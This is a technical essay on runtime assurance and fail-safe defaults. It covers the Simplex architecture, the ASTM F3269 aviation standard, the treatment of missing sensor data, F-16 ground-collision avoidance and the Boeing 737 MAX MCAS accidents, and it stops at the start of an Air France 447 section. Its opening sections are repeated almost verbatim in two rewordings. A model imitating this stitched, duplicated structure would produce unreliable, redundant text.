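# Fail-safe defaults and human authority in runtime assurance for autonomous decision systems

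## Runtime assurance, missing information and human authority

Runtime assurance checks an automated system's actions while it operates and switches to a simpler, trusted behaviour when a check fails. Engineers use it when they cannot prove in advance that the main controller will always behave well. That controller may be a neural network flying a drone, a planning program too large to verify or, in some designs, a person. The checking part is small enough to verify thoroughly, so engineers can rely on it to keep the whole system safe.

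A check needs information, such as the height of the ground ahead, the speed of a car or the list of people who may open a file. When that information does not arrive, the machine still has to do something. Its design determines whether the action goes ahead and whether a person can change the outcome, even if the designers never considered the case. The problem arises in aircraft, railway signalling, reactor shutdown systems and insulin pumps, and more recently in AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer.

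### Controller, monitor, switch and fallback

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes runtime assurance as a filter between a controller and the machine it steers. A complex controller, which nobody has fully verified, proposes a command, and a trusted monitor checks the command and the machine's state against a set of limits. If the check passes, a switch lets the command through unchanged. If the check fails, the switch replaces the command with the output of a simpler fallback controller, which for a ground robot may only brake. Other designs alter the command just enough to make it safe instead of replacing it. Both kinds of design need a current reading of the machine's state.

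Runtime assurance works only if the fallback takes over in time. *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots by Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, uses a monitor that samples the state at a fixed interval Δ and checks whether the robot could leave its safe region within the next Δ. If it could, the fallback takes over at once. The complex controller regains control only after the robot has reached a smaller region well inside the safe one. The gap between the two regions also helps keep control from switching rapidly back and forth.

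The monitor has to act before harm becomes unavoidable, which can be well before anything looks wrong. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car approaching a wall. In units where the hardest possible braking equals 1, a car at distance d can stop in time only if its speed is at most √(2d). At distance 8 the limit is 4, so a car moving at speed 3 is safe. Two seconds later, at the same speed, the car is at distance 2, where the limit is 2, and it can no longer avoid the wall. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that break no rule now from the smaller set of states in which the machine can keep obeying the rules indefinitely.

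### From Simplex to an aviation standard

The design with a single switch is called the Simplex architecture. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the term to a 1998 paper by Danbing Seto and colleagues, and its use in aerospace to a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity".

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. Suppose programmers have a slow sorting program they have verified and a fast one they cannot verify. They start a timer and let the fast program rearrange the items through an interface that prevents it from adding, deleting or changing any. When the fast program finishes, a short verified routine checks in one pass that the list is in order. If the list is out of order, or if the timer runs out first, the slow program does the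 sorting. The output is therefore correct whatever the fast program does. The example also covers missing information, because the system handles a late answer the same way as a wrong one.

Physical control is harder because there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is to check only whether the machine, after carrying out the command, would still be in a state from which the simple controller could keep it stable. The system rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest. Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose elaborate flight software should keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller can handle. That second controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation whose committee Sha chaired, treats Simplex more generally as a way to combine two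 algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory used the name "run time assurance" for the framework in 2013, and a 2015 study added designs with several fallbacks. The standards body ASTM International published its first standard on the method, F3269, in 2017. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), describes an architecture with five parts. The Complex Function is the unverified controller, the Safety Monitor and Recovery Function are the monitor and fallback, and the RTA Switch connects one source of commands to the aircraft. The Input Manager checks data before it reaches the monitor and the fallback.

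ASTM sets two nested limits. Crossing the inner one, the trigger threshold, brings in the fallback. Crossing the outer one means that the assurance system itself has failed. Designers must also work out where the protection applies. They take the set of operating conditions in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour, D_M, and the set in which at least one fallback can keep the aircraft safe, D_RF. The system has coverage only where the two overlap:

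D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M

ASTM forbids operation outside that overlap. A monitor cannot detect anything without inputs, so on a strict reading, an aircraft whose monitor has lost its data is outside the monitor's coverage, even if it has not moved. The numbered requirements do not address this case explicitly. They require the designer to detect and handle component failures, but do not specify how to handle them.

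### Four kinds of missing information

Information can be absent, stale, invalid or never evaluated, and each kind calls for its own test.

Information is absent if it never arrived, as when a sensor has gone silent or a program looks for a file that is not there. The usual test is a heartbeat, a signal that a component sends at regular intervals so that its silence is noticeable. Information is stale if it arrived but the situation has since changed. In the example of the car and the wall, a monitor using the two-second-old distance of 8 would compute a limit of 4 and pass a car that can no longer stop. The monitor can detect this problem only by checking the reading's age, because the number is well formed and was once true.

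Invalid information arrives on time but has a value that cannot be correct. ASTM gives the example of a compass reading stored as a 32-bit integer, a format that allows values in the billions, although a heading must lie between 0 and 360 degrees. The Input Manager must catch such values and mark or drop them. It must also attach quality figures, such as update rate and latency, to everything it passes on. These figures would let a monitor recognise stale data.

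In the "never evaluated" case, unlike the others, the data may be perfectly good, but the check did not run. It crashed or timed out, or somebody forgot to switch it on for this type of action. Inspecting the data will not reveal this, so something outside the check, like Sha's timer, has to detect that no answer came back.

In all four cases the correct result of the check is "unknown", but a check that can return only pass or fail has to record unknown cases as one or the other. Which one it records is often an accident. Suppose a program clears a vehicle for departure if its list of open faults is empty. At start-up the program creates an empty list and then fills it from a database. If the database is unreachable, the list stays empty, the check passes, and the vehicle departs. An empty list is evidence that the vehicle has no recorded faults only if the list finished loading, and the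 program can't tell whether it did by counting entries. The program has treated the missing information as clean, meaning as proof that no problem existed.

The fix is to record whether and when the list loaded. The check then returns pass if the list is complete, recent and empty. It returns fail if the list contains a current fault, even if only part of the list loaded, because one fault is enough to keep the vehicle in the depot. In all other cases it returns unknown. An incomplete list can show that there is a fault, but not that there are none. When an action depends on several checks, the combined result is fail if any check fails, pass if every check passes, and unknown otherwise.

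ASTM requires the monitor to select exactly one source of commands at any time, so somebody must map the third value, "unknown", to an action. A system fails closed if it withholds the action when a required check fails or is unknown, and fails open if it lets the action proceed when a required check could not be completed. Even a designer whose system always fails closed has reason to distinguish "unknown" from "fail", because a failed check calls for removing the hazard, while an unknown one calls for restoring the data.

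The fallback may also fail when information is missing. Under the standard, it accepts data only from the Input Manager, so losing one sensor can disable the fallback and deprive the monitor of data it needs at the same time. ASTM recommends that a fallback tell the monitor when it cannot produce an output, but this helps only if there is another fallback to choose.

### Two meanings of "fail-safe"

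In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for controlling who may use stored data. One of them, which they credit to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965, is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." The system refuses every request unless it finds a rule that allows it. A check like this, which must pass before an action can take effect, is a gate.

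They argue first that the designers of a large system will overlook some objects, and that an overlooked object is safer locked than open. Their second argument is that mistakes are easier to notice when a mechanism grants permission than when it lists exclusions. A mistake in granting permission tends to shut out somebody who should have access, and that person soon complains. If the mechanism lists exclusions instead, a mistake tends to let somebody in and may go unnoticed in normal use. So the principle favours the default whose failures people will see. I think this reasoning holds up better than the simpler claim that refusing is harmless.

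## Runtime assurance, missing information and human authority

Runtime assurance means checking an automated system's actions while it operates and switching to a simpler, trusted behaviour when a check fails. Engineers use it when they cannot prove in advance that the main controller will always behave well. That controller may be a neural network flying a drone, a planning program too large to verify or, in some designs, a person. The checking part is comparatively small, so engineers can verify it thoroughly and rely on it for the safety of the whole system.

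A check needs information, such as the height of the ground ahead, the speed of a car or the list of people who may open a file. When that information is missing, the machine still has to do something. Its design determines, on purpose or by oversight, whether the action goes ahead and whether a person can change the outcome. The problem occurs in aircraft, railway signalling, reactor shutdown systems and insulin pumps, and more recently in AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer.

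### Controller, monitor, switch and fallback

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes runtime assurance as a filter between a controller and the machine it steers. The complex controller, which nobody has fully verified, proposes a command. A trusted monitor checks the command and the machine's state against a set of limits. If the command passes, a switch lets it through unchanged; otherwise, the switch replaces it with the output of the fallback, a simpler controller. For a ground robot, the fallback may only brake. Other designs alter the command just enough to make it safe instead of replacing it. Both kinds of design need a current reading of the machine's state.

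Runtime assurance works only if the system switches to the fallback in time. In *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots by Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, the monitor samples the state at a fixed interval Δ and checks whether the robot could leave its safe region within the next Δ. If it could, the fallback takes over. The complex controller regains control only after the robot has reached a smaller region inside the safe one. The gap between the two regions helps prevent control from switching rapidly back and forth.

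The monitor has to act before harm becomes unavoidable, which can be well before anything looks wrong. Hobbs and colleagues use a car approaching a wall as an example. In units where the hardest possible braking equals 1, a car at distance d can stop in time only if its speed is at most √(2d). At distance 8 the limit is 4, so a car moving at speed 3 is safe. Two seconds later, at the same speed, the car is at distance 2, where the limit is 2, so it can no longer avoid the wall even though it hasn't hit it yet. Hobbs and colleagues therefore separate the states that break no rule at present from the smaller set of states in which the machine can keep obeying the rules indefinitely.

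### From Simplex to an aviation standard

Engineers call the design with a single switch the Simplex architecture. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the term to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues, and its use in aerospace to Lui Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity".

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose programmers have verified a slow sorting program and have a fast one they cannot verify. They let the fast program rearrange the items through an interface that prevents it from adding, deleting or changing any, and they start a timer. When the fast program finishes, a short verified routine checks whether the list is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program has not finished when the timer runs out, the slow program sorts the items. The output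 is therefore correct whatever the fast program does. The example also includes a rule for missing information, which is to treat a late answer like a wrong one.

Physical control is harder because there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha therefore checks only whether the machine, after carrying out the command, would still be in a state from which the simple controller could keep it stable. Sha would reject any command that might lead to instability and accept the rest. In the Boeing 777, for example, the elaborate flight software should keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller can handle. The second controller uses control laws from the older 747, which by Sha's account had been in use for over 25 years. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation whose committee Sha chaired, treats Simplex more generally as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system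 keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

According to Nagarajan and colleagues, researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory called the framework "run time assurance" in 2013, and a 2015 study considered designs with several fallbacks. ASTM International published its first standard on the method, F3269, in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), describes a system with five parts. The Complex Function is the unverified controller, the Safety Monitor and Recovery Function are the monitor and fallback, and the RTA Switch connects one source of commands to the aircraft. The fifth part, the Input Manager, checks data before it reaches the monitor and the fallback.

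ASTM sets two nested limits. Crossing the inner one, the trigger threshold, brings in the fallback. Crossing the outer one means that the assurance system itself has failed. Designers must also work out where the protection applies. They take the set of operating conditions in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour, D_M, and the set in which at least one fallback can keep the aircraft safe, D_RF. The system has coverage only where the two overlap:

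D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M

ASTM forbids use of the system outside that overlap. A monitor without inputs cannot detect anything, so on a strict reading, an aircraft whose monitor has lost its data is outside that monitor's coverage, wherever it is flying. The numbered requirements do not explicitly address that case. They require the designer to detect and handle component failures but do not specify how to handle them.

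### Four kinds of missing information

Information can be absent, stale, invalid or never evaluated, and each kind calls for its own test.

Information is absent when it never arrived, for example because a sensor has stopped sending or a file is missing. A common test is a heartbeat, a signal that a component sends at regular intervals so that its silence is noticeable. Information is stale when it did arrive but conditions have changed since. In the example of the car and the wall, a monitor still using the two-second-old distance of 8 would compute a limit of 4 and approve a car that can no longer stop in time. The distance is well formed and was once correct, so only its age shows that it is unreliable.

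Invalid information arrives on time but has a value that cannot be right. ASTM's example is a compass reading stored as a 32-bit integer, a format that allows values in the billions, although a heading must lie between 0 and 360 degrees. The Input Manager must catch such values and mark or drop them. It must also attach quality figures, such as update rate and latency, to everything it passes on. These figures would let a monitor recognise stale data.

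The "never evaluated" case differs from the others because the data may be perfectly good. The check crashed or timed out, or somebody forgot to switch it on for this type of action. Inspecting the data will not reveal this, so something outside the check, like Sha's timer, has to register that no result came back.

In all four cases the correct result of the check is "unknown", but a check that can return only pass or fail must report unknown cases as one or the other. Programmers often make that choice by accident. For example, a program might clear a vehicle for departure if its list of open faults is empty. At start-up the program creates an empty list and then fills it from a database. If the database is unreachable, the list stays empty and the program clears the vehicle. An empty list is evidence that the vehicle has no recorded faults only if the list loaded in full, so the program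 has treated missing information as proof that no problem existed.

The fix is to record whether and when the list loaded. The check then returns pass if the list is complete, recent and empty. It returns fail if the list contains a current fault, even if only part of the list arrived, because one fault is enough to keep the vehicle in the depot. In all other cases it returns unknown. When an action depends on several checks, their results combine in the same way. The combined result is fail if any check fails, pass if every check passes, and unknown otherwise.

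ASTM requires the monitor to select exactly one source of commands at any point in time, so a designer must decide what the system does when a check returns "unknown". A system fails closed if it withholds the action when a required check fails or is unknown. It fails open if it lets the action proceed when it could not complete a required check. Even a designer who always fails closed has reason to distinguish "unknown" from "fail", because a failed check calls for removing the hazard, while an unknown result calls for restoring the data.

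Losing one sensor can disable the monitor and the fallback at the same time, because under the standard the fallback accepts data only from the Input Manager. ASTM recommends that a fallback report to the monitor when it cannot produce an output, but this helps only if another fallback is available.

### Two meanings of "fail-safe"

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for controlling who may use stored data. One of them, which the paper credits to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, is the well-known principle of fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." The system refuses every request unless it finds a rule that allows it. A check like this, which must pass before an action may take effect, is a gate.

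Part of their argument is that the designers of a large system will overlook some objects, and an overlooked object is safer locked than open. They also argue that an error in a mechanism that grants permission tends to shut out somebody who should have access, which is noticed quickly, while an error in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to let in somebody who shouldn't, which may go unnoticed in normal use. The principle therefore favours the default whose failures people will see. This is a better argument than the claim that refusing is harmless, and it still has some force where refusing does a little harm.

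Saltzer and Schroeder also addressed a form of the stale data problem. Another of their principles is that the system should check every access, and they advised scepticism towards proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If somebody has since withdrawn a permission, the remembered result will still show it as valid.

Mechanical and electrical engineers instead call a device "fail-safe" if it moves to a harmless condition when it breaks. This sense of the term doesn't involve permission. The designer chooses the physical condition that does the least harm and uses gravity or a spring to produce it when the power fails. For example, air pressure holds a truck's spring brakes off, so the springs apply the brakes if a brake line bursts.

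The two meanings can require the same door to behave in opposite ways. When a fire cuts the power to an electric lock, a door that is fail-safe in the engineer's sense unlocks so that people can get out. Under default refusal, it stays locked because no valid permission has arrived. Saltzer and Schroeder could call a refusal "a safe situation" because they were writing about files, and refusing access to a file seldom does harm. Even so, they listed denying access to an authorised user as a security violation, so they did not regard refusal as harmless.

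Simplex falls between permission and exclusion, but is closer to exclusion because its complex controller keeps control until the monitor finds a reason to remove it. This is defensible because the monitor checks for any command that could lead to trouble, so uncertainty about the future counts against the controller. Uncertainty about the present is not handled the same way. In their drone experiments, Desai and colleagues assume that the components estimating the drone's position and speed are trustworthy and accurate within bounds. Their safety guarantee does not hold if that assumption is false.

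### What people may do

Human authority is a person's recognised power to approve, override, take over or stop an automated action. These powers differ mainly in when the person acts and what happens if nobody acts.

When an action needs prior approval, the system waits until someone agrees to it. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines this kind of rule as a "prescript", which people must follow before access and which creates an opportunity for human judgement. If the approver doesn't answer, the system doesn't act. A missing answer is a form of missing information, and a system that treats it as consent has failed open.

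An override changes one decision of the automation and leaves it in charge of the rest. A person may release an action that the monitor blocked, or cancel a fallback manoeuvre already under way. In a takeover, the person becomes the controller. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a design for a learning autopilot in which the automatic fallback comes first and the pilot second. The pilot can disengage the autopilot or take the yoke. They add that test programmes for autonomous vehicles commonly rely on a safety pilot as the fallback for everything the designers did not foresee. Stopping a system ends its current action without starting another, so it requires a safe state, which is a condition the system can hold without causing harm.

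Under the last three powers, the automation keeps running if the person does not respond. These powers also work only if that person has noticed the problem and has time to act. A marked-up comparison of the two editions of the standard, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), shows that the 2017 text counted human response time, where a design relied on it, as part of the time needed for recovery. If the car in the earlier example has one second left to brake, a driver who needs two seconds cannot serve as a fallback.

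It also matters which part of the system a person can switch off. In the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, the pilot can turn off the protection, which removes a safety check but does not stop the aircraft. The power to restart matters as well. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish designs that return control as soon as the danger has passed from "latched" designs, which keep the fallback in control until a release condition is met. That condition may be a human operator's decision.

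The 2021 standard allows a human to act as either the untrusted complex controller or the trusted fallback. Sha's example of an unverifiable component is a patient after surgery who can press a button for more morphine. The pump as a whole has to be safe whatever the patient does. Letting that patient override the dose limit would defeat its purpose, although a nurse might reasonably have an override. A promise that "a human can always override" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which people can override which decisions.

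### When blocking is worth its cost

Whether to fail closed is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a check has returned unknown. Let p be the probability that a hazard is present given that the information is missing, H the cost of proceeding into the hazard, and B the cost of blocking an action that was in fact harmless. Proceeding costs pH on average. Blocking costs (1 − p)B, if a block does no damage when the hazard is real. Blocking is the cheaper choice when pH > (1 − p)B, which rearranges to

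p > B / (B + H)

With B = 1 and H = 999, the threshold is 1/1000, or 0.1%. If p is 0.2%, the rule requires a block, and no hazard will be present in 998 of every 1,000 blocks. A long record of needless interventions (blocks, stops or shutdowns when no hazard was present) therefore doesn't prove that somebody set the rule wrongly. When B and H are equal, the threshold rises to 50%.

Hobbs and colleagues make a similar comparison in words. Lift doors should almost never miss a person standing between them, but a few false alarms are tolerable because there are nearly always stairs. Where an interruption has serious consequences, designers can tolerate far fewer false alarms. B also grows with repetition, so a designer who counts only the delay from a single block will set it too low. ASTM's 2017 text warned that nuisance triggers undermine users' confidence as well as efficiency, and people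 who have lost confidence in a protection may turn it off.

Estimating p is hard, and the most common mistake is to use the ordinary rate of hazards instead. Data may go missing because of the hazard itself, as when a fire burns through the cable of the detector that should report it. Suppose a hazard is present on 1 occasion in 10,000, and the sensor drops out for unrelated reasons on 1 occasion in 1,000. If the hazard has no effect on the sensor, a dropout is not evidence of a hazard, so p stays at 0.01%, well under the 0.1% threshold, and the system should proceed. Now suppose the hazard destroys the sensor half the time. In 10 million occasions there will be 1,000 hazards, of which 500 disable the sensor, and 9,999 dropouts with no hazard. So p is 500 out of 10,499, about 4.8%, nearly fifty times the threshold. The system should no longer proceed by default, even though the sensor is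 as reliable as before in ordinary conditions. An attacker who can jam a sensor can deliberately create the same link between missing data and danger.

The other limit concerns the assumption that a block does no damage when the hazard is real. Let C be the harm that follows when the system blocks and the hazard is there anyway. The condition becomes

p > B / (B + H − C)

as long as C is smaller than H. With B = 1, H = 999 and C = 900, the threshold moves from 0.1% to 1%. If C is as large as H, blocking gains nothing at any value of p. Blocking can also be dangerous when there was no hazard to begin with, as when a car stops in a tunnel or a pump withholds a drug that the patient needed. Then B is no longer a small inconvenience, and the threshold climbs with it.

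The choice of a fail-safe default depends largely on whether a safe state exists and whether the machine can reach it with the information it still has. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a ground vehicle, or an aircraft that can land vertically, may be able to stop somewhere safe, whereas a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving and might fly a safe circle instead. It can do so only while it has fuel and working instruments. When an aircraft is already close to the ground, withholding a command is also a choice about where it goes next.

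## Automatic flight protection in the F-16 and the Boeing 737 MAX

The F-16 fighter and the Boeing 737 MAX airliner both have software that can move the controls without the pilot's consent. In the F-16, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. In the 737 MAX, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) lowers the nose when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. Auto GCAS does nothing if the data it depends on have failed, but the original MCAS could not detect that its data were wrong, and it played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people.

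### How Auto GCAS recovers an aircraft

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are unconscious, disoriented or looking elsewhere. Lockheed Martin, which developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with the US Air Force and NASA, attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents on its web page *Auto GCAS*. In runtime assurance terms, the pilot is the complex controller and a single fixed manoeuvre is the fallback.

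The computer continuously simulates what would happen if it took over now. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a flight report on a test version from 1998, describes a model of the F-16 that accounts for the fuel burnt, the weight and drag of the weapons, and the computer's processing delay. The simulated aircraft rolls until its wings are level, then pulls up. Meanwhile, the computer takes the terrain ahead from a stored digital map and reduces it to a two-dimensional profile. If the simulated path comes within a safety margin of that profile, the computer starts the real recovery.

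The version now in service follows the same steps. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article in the Air Force's own magazine, it first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5g, so the pilot feels five times their normal weight. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is on a safe path. The 1998 version announced this handover with a recorded "You got it!"

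Altitude alone would be a poor trigger because the height needed to pull out of a dive depends on the aircraft's speed and dive angle. In a 5g pull-up, about 4g is left to bend the flight path after supporting the aircraft's weight. At speed V, the path is then roughly an arc of radius R = V²/(4g), and pulling out of a dive at angle γ takes R(1 − cos γ) of height. At 800 feet per second (about 470 knots), R is about 5,000 feet, so a pull-out takes about 670 feet from a 30-degree dive and about 2,500 feet from a 60-degree dive. If the aircraft has to roll upright first, it loses nearly 700 feet more for each second of rolling in the 60-degree dive.

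The developers wanted the automatic recovery to start as late as possible, to avoid interrupting pilots who were flying low on purpose. Hobbs and colleagues describe a 1995 study in which pilots flew at the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured each recovery by its "time available", which is zero if the aircraft would just scrape the ground. They chose a threshold of 1.5 seconds, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up before less time than that remained, so an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance. In the 60-degree dive above, 1.5 seconds corresponds to about 1,000 feet.

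*Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) turns this into two conditions. The recovery must use the strongest command the aircraft allows, and its lowest point must just reach the edge of a keep-out zone above the ground. The manoeuvre is so violent because a gentler one would have to start earlier, when the pilot might still have the situation under control.

Shapiro reports that Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure in flight tests that ended in 2010. It entered service in late 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

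By the latest count, the F-16's anti-crash system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The chief executive of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch gave these figures at a conference at Tel Aviv University, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. They may be out of date, because Lockheed Martin's web page, parts of which date from 2019, lists the same totals.

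### Why preventing collisions comes third

Auto GCAS has three main requirements, in order of priority, and the higher one prevails when two conflict. The first is to do no harm, which Shapiro explains as never putting the aircraft out of control, beyond its own or the pilot's limits, or in a dangerous situation. The second is not to interfere with low flying, air combat, weapons delivery or close formation. The third is to prevent collisions.

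Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers during development that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The requirements also forbid automatic recovery during landing and aerial refuelling, when a sudden 5g pull-up could cause an accident.

Besides turning the system off, the pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one by hand, and choose between a normal mode and one with smaller safety margins for very low flying. In the 1998 programme, the developers at first let pilots steer against the automatic manoeuvre, but found that the aircraft could lose hundreds of feet if the pilot steered the wrong way for 0.3 seconds. They then locked out the pilot's roll and yaw commands during a recovery. The pilot could still pull up harder, or cancel the recovery with a switch on the control stick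 or a firm push on the stick.

Airliners' collision warning systems leave more control with the crew. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) explains that the system that detects other aircraft warns the pilot and recommends a manoeuvre. Auto GCAS is allowed to act by itself mainly because an unconscious F-16 pilot cannot follow a recommendation.

### When navigation or terrain data fail

A recovery based on false data can cause the crash it is supposed to prevent. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a failed inertial navigation system, the unit that tracks the aircraft's motion and attitude. If it indicated that an upright aircraft was upside down, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft over and pull it into the ground. Monitors therefore check the supporting systems, and Auto GCAS must not start a recovery while any of those systems has failed. It becomes available again when the failure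 clears.

The protection can keep working after losing one source of data. The 1998 version used a radar altimeter to compare the ground below with the stored map, which could reveal a wrong position as well as a missing one. When the aircraft flew upside down, the altimeter lost its reading and the software used inertial altitude instead. Other losses have no such backup. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former Taiwanese F-16 instructor points out that Auto GCAS cannot work if the mission computer that supplies its data has failed.

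When Auto GCAS loses its data, it fails open for the pilot, whose commands go through unchecked, and fails closed for its own pull-up, which is blocked. Calling either default "cautious" makes sense only after someone has decided which action is dangerous.

When navigation fails with a capable pilot at the controls, pulling up automatically is usually more dangerous than not pulling up. Suppose a collision is imminent in 1 of every 10,000 navigation failures, and a needless pull-up on bad data destroys the aircraft 1 time in 1,000. If Auto GCAS pulled up at every failure, over 10,000 failures it would destroy about ten aircraft and save at most one. These numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds as long as imminent collisions are much rarer than fatal pull-ups.

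This argument's weak point is its assumption that the pilot is still capable. In December 2023 an F-16 crashed off Kunsan Air Base in South Korea after its navigation unit failed in bad weather. US Air Force investigators found that the pilot then relied on a standby instrument that contradicted the others, and became disoriented. Auto GCAS exists partly to protect disoriented pilots, but this kind of navigation failure is also a reason for it not to act. In another F-16 crash in South Korea, in May 2023, a partial power failure began 11 seconds after take-off. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that both the inertial navigation system and Auto GCAS had failed within another 30 seconds.

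If navigation failures led to a dive 1 time in 100, the same calculation would give up to 100 aircraft saved and about ten destroyed, assuming the pull-up works. But when the failed unit is the one the computer uses to determine which way is up, a pull-up may save few of the 100 and destroy many more than ten. Withholding the pull-up is still the better choice, although it leaves a disoriented pilot without help.

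If only the terrain map is missing, the computer still has the aircraft's attitude, so it could carry out a recovery safely, but it can't determine when one is needed. A spoken warning at low altitude might be useful in this case. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) lists requirements for another ground-avoidance system, which include separate advisory, warning and automatic recovery modes and a safe state for each kind of failure. This seems better than applying one rule to all missing data.

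A pilot also needs to know when the protection stops working. Hobbs and colleagues list some of the Auto GCAS requirements, including a notice when the aircraft is too slow for a recovery, but none for a failed subsystem. The list is partial, so F-16s may still have such a warning. A pilot who was not warned of a failure might fly lower than they would have dared to without Auto GCAS.

### MCAS and the two accidents

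The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they sit further forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the engine casings produce lift, which makes the nose easier to raise than regulations allow. Boeing added MCAS to correct this. When the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the angle of attack was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface at the tail.

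The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds. Pilots could reverse this with the trim switches on the control column, but MCAS could act again five seconds after they released the switches if the sensor still showed a high angle. The software did not limit how many times this could happen. Pulling back on the column, which interrupted nose-down trim on earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS. Boeing had left MCAS out of the crew's manuals.

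Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the left sensor, which then read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who did not trim enough to counter it. A different crew had faced the same fault on the previous flight and survived by cutting power to the stabiliser's trim motor, but they did not record this in the aircraft's log.

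Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. Soon after take-off, the left sensor showed an angle of attack of about 75 degrees and the right one about 15. This crew also cut power to the trim motor, as Boeing had advised after the first accident. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser with the hand wheel. They restored power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

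Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (2022) concluded that the probable cause was repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, triggered by false sensor readings. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that the bureau had said too little about the crew's performance. The Indonesian investigators had listed nine contributing factors, including the design of MCAS, poor maintenance, and the crew's handling of the emergency.

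Boeing accepted a single sensor because it assumed pilots would recognise a false activation and correct it. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but without simulating the failed sensor that might cause the movement. A real sensor failure also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall, and sets off airspeed and altitude warnings. The pilots in the simulator therefore had a much easier problem than the crews of the two flights that crashed.

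The fault in the Lion Air sensor would have been hard to detect from its readings alone. A value 21 degrees too high may still be a possible angle for an aircraft in trouble, so a check for impossible values could miss it. Comparing the two sensors' readings would have exposed the fault at once. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to display an alert when the sensors disagreed, but because of a software error the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which the Lion Air aircraft did not have.

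### What the redesign changed

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cleared the redesigned 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020. The new software compares the readings from the two sensors. If they differ by more than a threshold, it disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and alerts the crew. Comparing two readings can show that one sensor is wrong but not which one, so the software does not select one to rely on.

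The other changes matter if both sensors are wrong in the same way, because comparing them would not reveal the error. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser so far that pilots can no longer control the aircraft by pulling on the column. A crew should therefore be able to overcome a false activation even if they never work out its cause.

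Like Auto GCAS, MCAS now leaves control to the pilot when its data are doubtful. The FAA concluded from flight tests that the 737 MAX is stable with or without MCAS, so switching it off does little harm in ordinary flight. The original design made the wrong trade-off, creating a serious risk from false activations to protect against a condition that airline pilots seldom meet.

### Air France 447

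Automation that has been flying the aircraft can also create danger by withdrawing. On June 1, 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, encountered ice crystals that blocked its pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. When the computers detected inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual stall protection.

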